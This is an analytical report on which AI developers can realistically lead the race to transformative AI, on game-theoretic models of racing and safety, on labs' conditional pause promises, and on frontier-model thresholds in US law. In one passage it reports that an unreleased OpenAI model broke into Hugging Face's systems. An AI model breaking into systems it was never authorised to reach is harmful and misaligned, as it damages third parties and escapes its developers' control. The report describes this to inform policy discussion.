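The leading Chinese developers have good researchers but too few chips. Microsoft has chips, money and access to other companies' best models, but it has never built a leading model of its own. The newest American labs have famous founders but far less compute. These cases help test whether a developer can be a live player with only one or two strengths.

### Microsoft's long wait

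In January 2026, Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that he thought Microsoft was holding back by choice, and compared it to a distance runner who stays a little behind the leaders to save energy. Waiting seemed reasonable to him because Microsoft might spend heavily and still end up a bit behind. He expected it to invest much more as its OpenAI licence neared its end.

Microsoft can afford to compete in the race to build transformative AI. It made a profit of about $102 billion in the year to June 2025. It also has plenty of chips, but it has promised a lot of that computing capacity to customers. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Anthropic is another large customer.

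Microsoft also held back partly because its earlier contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI independently. In August 2025 it released its own language model, MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100 chips, less than 1% of what OpenAI had that December. The October agreement lifted the restriction, and within weeks Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to work on superintelligence.

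A year later Microsoft was still building important products on its partners' models. In October 2026 its subsidiary GitHub released Copilot Fusion, which divides programming work between models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 on an index of coding agents and cost half as much per task, according to a summary published with Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). This is good engineering and may be a better business than training a slightly worse model. But it doesn't bring Microsoft closer to building transformative AI first, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide when Microsoft gets their next models.

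The best public account of Microsoft's own research in 2026 is John Langford's *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026). Langford, who has just left Microsoft, helped found AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people inside Microsoft Research, after ChatGPT convinced him that researchers working alone were too slow. In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division. Langford describes the division's philosophy as scaling, "and aggressively not research", and says that its leaders didn't really want his group. By November, he and all the group's other founding leaders had decided to leave.

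Langford gives one side of a dispute, and he concedes that returns to scale are more predictable than returns to research. A company trying to catch up might sensibly put everyone to work on one large model, and the merger could even be the start of the late sprint that Labenz predicted. But some of the problems Langford reports don't depend on who was right about scaling. He says his group was often badly short of compute, even though Microsoft is one of the world's largest owners of it, and that he knew of at least four separate efforts at the company to build model-training software. Abundant resources don't help much if the people who need them can't get them, or if several teams duplicate work.

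The merger also weakens Labenz's comparison with the distance runner. He had counted Microsoft's smaller-scale basic research in its favour, and some of the people who did that research have now left. If Microsoft AI relies on scale alone, it will be repeating what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already done, and will have to outspend them to overtake them.

### "Finalists" and newcomers

*Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an essay published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital around the middle of 2025, contrasts two groups of developers. A year earlier, the cost of large models had reduced the field to five "finalists": Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each had a model about as good as GPT-4 and enough capital to keep scaling. Newcomers such as Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines and DeepSeek then entered the race,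 claiming that talent mattered more than compute. Sequoia thought the finalists were coming round to the same view, since Meta was paying researchers huge sums despite its enormous data centres.

Sequoia had a financial interest in the argument, having invested in SSI in 2024. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, from November 2025, is more skeptical. Training one frontier-sized model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Axios expected even the smartest approach to need billions in infrastructure, if not trillions. Start-ups also need data, as well as investors willing to accept years of losses. Axios suggested that promising ones might end up belonging to the large companies their founders had left.

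The two views can be reconciled, because talent can attract the money that buys compute. Anthropic raised money this way, but it started in 2021, when a leading model was much cheaper to build. A lab that starts now has to raise more before it has anything to sell.

The two best-known newcomers have gone about this differently:

| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, June 2024 | Mira Murati and five others, early 2025 |
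| Money raised | About $7 billion, then a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | About $2 billion, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia |
| Compute | Mainly Google's TPUs until July 2026; Nvidia chips to come | At least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, planned from early 2027 |
| Co-founders lost | One of three | Three of six |
| Released by early December 2026 | Apparently nothing | A tool for customising models, and the Inkling family of models |

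### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and, before that, one of the three creators of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the modern AI boom. His company's only goal is the one in its name, safe superintelligence, and it doesn't plan to sell anything before reaching it. Only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Gross left in June 2025 for Meta, which had tried to buy the company, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

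Sutskever thinks the leaders' approach is nearing its limits. In an interview described in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and argued that research once again matters most. More data and compute would still improve models, but wouldn't fix what he sees as their basic fault, that they generalise much worse than people do. A model can excel at one task and fail when the setting changes slightly.

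The leading companies have kept improving quickly in 2026, which counts against the stronger versions of this view. He could still be right that a different method would learn far more from the same experience. SSI has published no research, so outsiders have to judge it by what its investors do.

Nvidia announced its $5 billion investment in July, after seeing some of SSI's secret work. SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within twelve months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Nvidia knows far more about AI than most investors, so its decision is real evidence that SSI has something interesting. But *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) points out that Nvidia also gained a customer that had depended on Google's chips. Some of the money will presumably return to Nvidia as orders. Nvidia has guaranteed up to twenty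 times the amount of this investment for OpenAI's site in Ohio.

In August there were signs that SSI would soon release its first model. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release it that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, then announced that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year, but he didn't name the developer. His firm has invested in both SSI and Thinking Machines, so it gains from excitement about either. According to an unverified rumour the same day, a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning from its work after training ends. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also reported that a launch might be near. More than three months later there was still no public sign of the model.

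### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and John Schulman, her chief scientist at Thinking Machines, co-founded OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that investors put in close to $2 billion at that valuation before the company had a product. By November 2025 it was discussing a $50 billion valuation.

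Then the founding team broke up. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* describes a meeting at which three senior people unhappy with the company's direction asked Murati to give Barret Zoph, the technical chief, the final say on technical decisions. She replied that she was unhappy with Zoph's productivity. The three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving together, and they left in January. The fundraising also failed. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was in talks at a $40 billion valuation in September 2026, and in November it was reportedly seeking $5 billion at that valuation.

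Five billion dollars would pay for about six weeks of compute at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending. It is also small compared with Thinking Machines' own plans. The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes 'significant investment' in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the cost of the gigawatt the company has agreed to use at tens of billions of dollars. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) describes the deal as a sign that Murati means to compete at the frontier. If the systems arrive on time, Thinking Machines will have about half as much power in 2027 as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

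Unlike SSI, it has released models that outsiders can test. The first, Inkling, appeared in July 2026. It uses 41 billion parameters for each word-piece and learned from 45 trillion word-pieces, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). By the usual rule its initial training took about

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, that comes to only $23 million. A small lab can therefore pay for one respectable training run. The experiments before it, the staff and the next several attempts cost far more.

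Thinking Machines admitted that Inkling was not the strongest model available. It wanted a good base for customers to adapt. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of training used data from other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot. The American lab was therefore, at first, partly following a Chinese company that was itself following other developers.

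Thinking Machines Lab's models have improved quickly since then. Inkling 2 Small, released on 5 November, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points more than the earlier small model and level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis found that it will be the best open-weight model from outside China once its weights are public. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58 on the same generation of the index a week earlier. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports a score of 25.4% on FrontierCode 2.0, about half of what Claude Fable 5.2 achieved that month. A larger Inkling 2 might narrow the gap, but nothing released so far suggests that the lab has a method the leaders lack.

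### What a new method would have to be worth

A small lab becomes a live player if it finds a method that more than makes up for having less compute, and then either keeps the method secret long enough or raises money fast enough to use it before the leaders do.

SSI doesn't disclose its compute, but suppose it was spending $1 billion a year on compute before the Nvidia deal. At $3 an hour, that would rent about 38,000 H100 equivalents. Renting ten times as many, or 380,000, for a year would cost more than SSI can comfortably pay from everything it has raised. If OpenAI's fleet triples every year, it will reach about nine million H100 equivalents by mid-2027. With half of those going to research, OpenAI would still have twelve times as much research compute as SSI would have with 380,000.

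Now let *g* be the number of times more progress that SSI's method gets from each chip, and *G* the leader's advantage in chips. SSI is ahead in effective compute if *g* is greater than *G*. If the leader's compute triples every year and SSI's stands still, that advantage lasts

12 × ln(*g* / *G*) / ln 3 months.

With *G* at 12, a method that made each chip 24 times as productive would keep SSI ahead for less than eight months. If investors let SSI double its compute every year, the same method would keep it ahead for about twenty months, provided that nobody copied it. (The comparison breaks down if the method allows something that no amount of compute can achieve by present means. Continual learning might be an example.)

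Known improvements are much smaller. Langford's group at Microsoft designed the Full Bandwidth Transformer, which makes a model more capable by feeding its internal results back through it. Langford cites experiments at ByteDance suggesting that a variant performs like an ordinary model twice its size. This could save the industry a lot of money, but a lab with a twelfth of the leader's compute would still be far behind.

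The same idea shows how hard it is to keep a method secret. On 20 November Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that runs its middle layers three times for every word-piece. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that a research version could handle 37-second tasks without writing down its reasoning when it used three passes, up from 16 seconds with one. Within a few months, at least three organisations were working on closely related designs, and all of them published. SSI is more secretive, but a lab that needs billions has to show its work to investors. If its method is convincing, rivals will also try harder to hire the few dozen people who understand it.

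### How developers leave the race

Two earlier start-ups show what can happen when money runs short. Inflection, which Suleyman co-founded, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology. The model's claimed efficiency had not been enough to keep the team together, and Suleyman's circle may have concluded that scale matters most, which would help to explain the philosophy Langford encountered at Microsoft AI.

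Adept raised more than $400 million to build AI that operates ordinary software. Its chief executive, David Luan, had been a senior manager at OpenAI. In June 2024 Luan and several colleagues joined Amazon, which licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that continuing to build its own large models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money.

Neither company went bankrupt. Both kept their names and went on serving businesses after losing the people most able to build a leading model. The way they dropped out of the race fits Axios' prediction fairly well, except that the larger companies hired the people and took a licence without buying the firm. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a small lab is still in the race by where its research leaders work and whether it still trains large models from scratch. A lab can keep raising money and releasing products long after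 it has given up on the frontier.

### Verdicts, 5 December 2026

Microsoft is not a live player if transformative AI arrives within about two years. It has no leading model, and the loss of AI Frontiers' leaders makes it less likely to build one soon. If the race lasts five years or more, Microsoft qualifies because it could pay for many attempts. The clearest sign that it was competing seriously would be a Microsoft model replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in its main products because it was better, not just cheaper.

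Safe Superintelligence is not a live player on the public evidence, though this is the least certain of the three verdicts. There is a small chance that it has a method that would change the race, and Nvidia has seen evidence that outsiders have not. Safe Superintelligence would immediately qualify as a live player if it produced a model that did something no leading model can do. If it has still shown nothing when its new compute arrives in mid-2027, Nvidia's investment should be treated as much weaker evidence that it has such a method.

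Thinking Machines Lab is not a live player. It is a capable maker of open, adaptable models and has recovered well from losing half its founders, but it is well behind the leaders and short of money for the compute it wants. Completing a funding round and releasing a large Inkling 2 that performs close to the best closed models would be reasons to reconsider.

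## What being in contention does to a developer's safety promises

Precautions take time and money, so a company that wants to be first has a reason to take fewer of them. Several leading developers have made promises that depend on their rivals, such as standing aside for a careful competitor or slowing down if everyone else does. Knowing how a race changes developers' choices helps in judging these promises.

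### The winner's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a contest between *n* teams. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference because they don't build the first AI.

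A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins one time in *n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

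*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because recklessness costs a team something only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. More enmity means less safety because losing hurts more.

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were more careful than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop some precautions and overtake it. A leader can therefore be careful when it is far ahead. Public knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous when the teams are nearly tied, because the leader then knows that it can't be careful and still win.

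The formulas give the following chances of disaster if μ is 2, which means that the full range of capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The numbers are useful only for comparing cases.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
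| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. If μ is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if capability and enmity both matter little, though complete ignorance is safer still.

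### Luck, delay and published rankings

The highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add some. In their version, which concerns two states, a state with a lead of *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 99% chance if it is 50. Making capabilities public has two effects. Rivals that turn out to be far apart compete less, and rivals that turn out to be close cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless small leads decide the race, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge.

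AI development seems to be on the safer side of that line for now, since a developer six months behind probably still has a reasonable chance of coming first. Small leads would matter more if self-improvement let the leader pull away. Ignorance drove the race to build the atomic bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

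Both models have each competitor choose its precautions once. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead let two firms watch and respond to each other. They assume that a firm that stops can't restart, and that only the leader's technology determines the risk. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past a definite point. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster, because neither can count on the other to respond promptly. Finding out faster isn't always better, though, because firms that trust each other only moderately may each be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

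In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down without stopping. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the top speed of AI development, and disaster becomes possible once the leader's AI gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, these amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the outcome depends on how they compare with the rate at which disaster threatens:

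- Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because racing pays better even when both do it.
- Between 0.5 and 1, each firm will pace if the other paces and race if the other races.
- Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does, so a permanent race is not stable.

Secrecy matters most in the middle range. If a firm can hide its newest model, it can build a lead before its rival responds, so the two can keep a safe pace only if that delay is short. With the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest delay that still allows a safe pace is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6.

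This affects whether people should publish rankings of AI developers. In November 2026 Epoch's index showed OpenAI and Anthropic almost tied, which is the most dangerous news in the 2013 model. But each company can test the other's models on the day they come out, so they learn little from a public index, though governments and everyone else learn more. A ranking could still do harm if it makes the race look closer than it is. For example, an American company that took DeepSeek's own benchmarks for V4 Pro at face value would have seen more reason to hurry than the government's tests justified. Information about unreleased models would help most, but no public ranking contains it.

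There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Fernández Domingos and Han expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

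A player's odds of choosing unsafe development nearly doubled if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because being ahead made players significantly safer in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only when both players had just chosen safe development. The researchers also looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed. The experiment modestly supports the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors, but it is little evidence of how companies with boards and lawyers would behave.

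### Whether a leader owes more

The models suggest one reason to hold a live player to a higher standard than other developers, which is that its choices decide the outcome. A developer with no chance of being first could have excellent or terrible precautions without changing the risk from the first transformative AI. (It could still do harm in other ways, for example by releasing a model that helps people make weapons.)

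Leading developers also meet new dangers first, so they can't learn from others' mistakes. In August 2026, OpenAI reported early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the highest cybersecurity danger level under the company's own rules. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

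The leader's speed also affects how much time everyone else has to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time for safety research with each generation of AI. If the leader takes six months instead of three to reach the next level, researchers have twice as long to study models at the current level.

Whether a leader that slows down alone hands the lead to someone less careful, as is usually argued, depends on how long it slows down, how far ahead it is and who comes second. OpenAI's response to the August findings is a useful test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it did smaller ones. It also began to monitor far more of its training,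 which took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored training itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development for safety reasons.

OpenAI said the new security work had caused great cost and delay, yet it released GPT-6 Astra by mid-September and was level with Anthropic in November. A pause of a few weeks, like Anthropic's eighteen-day suspension in June, makes little difference to who comes first. The objection that pausing lets a rival get ahead is much stronger against a six-month pause, or when the likely beneficiary is xAI rather than a company about as careful as the leader.

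Close followers have some responsibility too. In the 2013 model with public information, the second team's capability determines how careful the first can be, even though the second team never wins. A follower that publicly commits to precautions gives the leader less reason to drop its own. The leader may also be able to take more precautions than it thinks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

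### OpenAI's charter and its framework

OpenAI's best-known promise, made in its charter, is to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In theory this is a good promise, because it removes a competitor, and if there are only two teams, it ends the race. In the 2013 model, with μ at 2, full enmity and public capabilities, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 61%.

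OpenAI's charter doesn't specify who would judge whether a rival is careful enough or close enough to AGI. The decision would presumably fall to OpenAI's leaders, who would have to admit that they had lost. The test also works badly in a close race. If OpenAI thought Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, it would probably think much the same of itself. Because the promise covers only a project that gets close "before we do", two evenly matched companies could both pass the test without either having to help the other.

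The clause was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, it had survived the company's restructuring along with the rest of the charter. But Sam Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), leaves it out. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is milder, since a company can cooperate with a rival and still try to beat it.

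OpenAI's other conditional promise would apply much earlier. The company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out which dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and what it does if it finds them. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has worked out what the safeguards for a "Critical" model should be, it is supposed to "halt further development".

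A section on marginal risk allows exceptions if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's leadership makes the decision without needing outside approval, after recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group and with oversight from a committee of the board.

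The reasoning is fairly sound for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from an unguarded model, a second model that refuses them prevents less harm. The reasoning doesn't apply to a model that might escape control, because one company's runaway AI doesn't make another's harmless. Yet the exception covers all three areas, including self-improvement.

The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because it compares OpenAI with whichever rival released the unguarded system, and that rival is likely to be the least careful developer. If several developers adopted the same rule, they could all lower their safeguards to just above that rival's level without breaking their promises.

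In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but in August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, so the exception may change. The August pause was also the framework's first real test, and OpenAI met the requirement to halt only in part, stopping some training and continuing the rest. In OpenAI's favour, the evidence about Astra was preliminary, and the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

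### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026 and has since made any slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry. In June it called for a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, as Fudenberg and Koh report. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

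No agreed body would certify that the whole industry had slowed down, so each company's management would have to decide whether that condition was met. Management could use a single holdout as an excuse to continue. At Google DeepMind, it is also unclear whose statements would commit the laboratory, because Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question and no longer runs it.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index say Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The same four companies have the best overall grades in the index.

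A developer can move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one without retreating on safety. In the middle range of the pacing model, "I will go slowly as long as you do" is the strategy that keeps both firms safe. An unconditional pause might achieve less if rivals took advantage of it. But the conditional strategy works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and knows what would count as breaking the deal. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has agreed such terms with another firm, and until they do, their conditional promises commit them to very little.

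### Grades for safety

The leading developers mostly have the best safety records in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, though one might expect them to have the worst if being near the front wears down safety promises. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores, and the Future of Life Institute gives most of the other rankings.

| Place | Company | Result |
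|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) |
| 2 | OpenAI | C (2.28) |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | C (2.01) |
| 4 | Meta | Up from sixth |
| 5–6 | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | Above a fail |
| 7 | xAI | F; down from fourth |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F |
| 9 | Mistral (France) | F |

The three developers most likely to build transformative AI first also hold the top three places in the safety ranking. Among the other developers, the link between being ahead in the race and ranking well on safety is weaker. xAI is ahead of every Chinese company in the race but ranks below two of them on safety, and its safety rank fell even though its models were about to improve sharply.

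The grades cover six subjects: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They don't certify that any particular model is safe. They rely on public material and on what the companies supply, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. A rich company can employ people to write policies, publish tests and answer questionnaires, so part of the leaders' advantage probably comes from better paperwork. Only five of eight companies returned the survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

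The most important grade here is for existential safety, which includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI much more capable than today's. In December 2025 every company got a D or an F. Seven months later, the two leaders got only a D+. Developers near the front tend to have better policies, but they still lack a credible plan for controlling such AI.

The index also reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. This fits the experiment's finding that people tend to copy a rival's risky choice. But competition may not have been the cause, since all four faced the same change in politics.

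### Calls to slow down together

By summer 2026, many people inside the companies had concluded that no developer could solve this problem alone. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The signatories want the ability to slow down if necessary, which they don't think exists yet, but the statement does not call for a pause.

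More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, and several of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI itself endorsed the effort in a reply quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Support was uneven across developers. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, it had 1,134 names, with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, leaving 18 for everyone else, including xAI.

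Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in an essay on 6 September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He thought the best argument for moving fast was that the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI, but he warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The essay carries some weight because OpenAI had just paused some of its own training.

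According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei argued for pacing AI development in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front. This worry is reasonable, because limiting everyone's speed would preserve the current order and benefit the people asking for the limit. It is less persuasive as an explanation of their motives, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised suppliers enormous sums that they can pay only by growing quickly.

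Who would have to join depends mostly on how long the slowdown lasts. A developer left out of the agreement can take the lead if the others stop for longer than it takes to catch up. The lags estimated for late 2026 give a rough guide:

| Length of a full stop at the front | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|
| A few weeks | Either leader could do it alone at little cost |
| Two to three months | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
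| About six months | Those three, Meta and xAI |
| A year or more | All five and the leading Chinese developers |

The table probably overstates how many participants are needed. Followers usually take longer to reach the leader's present level than their lag suggests, and those that learn from the leaders' models would slow down if the leaders did. A leader that slowed down would also keep its lead longer than one that stopped completely. But a secret effort could add to the list. Safe Superintelligence, for example, might have a method that nobody outside has seen.

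The more developers join an agreement, the more likely it is that at least one will cheat. If each developer had a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, an agreement between two would hold 81% of the time and one between five only 59%. The US government could make an agreement binding on the five American companies, which is one reason the July statement was addressed to the government. A slowdown of a year would need China as well.

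Any agreement lasting more than a few weeks would also need a way to check what companies are doing internally. If the standards body that Hassabis proposed in summer 2026 tested only models about to go on sale, a company could break the agreement for months before anyone noticed. The body would be far more useful if it could examine models still in training and the computing power behind them, so that each developer could see whether its rivals had slowed down.

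## How laws decide which developers carry the heaviest duties

None of the main AI laws uses the term "live player". A developer's chance of building transformative AI first is a forecast, and a regulator would struggle to justify fining a company under a rule that applied to it only because of a forecast. Lawmakers instead use stand-ins, mostly the computing power used to train a model and the revenue of the company that made it. These measures easily identify OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they work much less well for a rich laboratory that sells nothing or a developer that builds good models with little computing power.

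### What makes a usable threshold

A legal threshold compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds it under stricter rules. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds for AI by what they measure:

- the developer, such as its revenue or number of employees;
- the cost of the model, usually its training compute in FLOP;
- the model's abilities, such as how well it finds flaws in software;
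- its impact, such as how many businesses use it.

They advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the rule. Revenue is a sensible criterion if the aim is to spare start-ups, while a model's test results fit better if the aim is to stop people misusing it.

A threshold also has to work in practice. A company can estimate training compute before it starts, but it learns a model's abilities only after training and its number of users only after release. People have to agree on how to measure the quantity, and outsiders should be able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule as a warning, because companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them and many then took no action.

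Compute does well on timing but is harder for outsiders to check. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither Europe nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers shouldn't use compute alone and that it works best as an easy-to-apply first filter. They also warn against ordinary measures of company size, since a small company such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model. California's law, passed three months later, combines compute with revenue.

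### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

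| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A basic report on each new frontier model | A safety framework, and a summary of each model's risk assessments |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Summaries of risks from using models in-house, normally every three months |
| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | An anonymous reporting channel inside the company |
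| State penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities.

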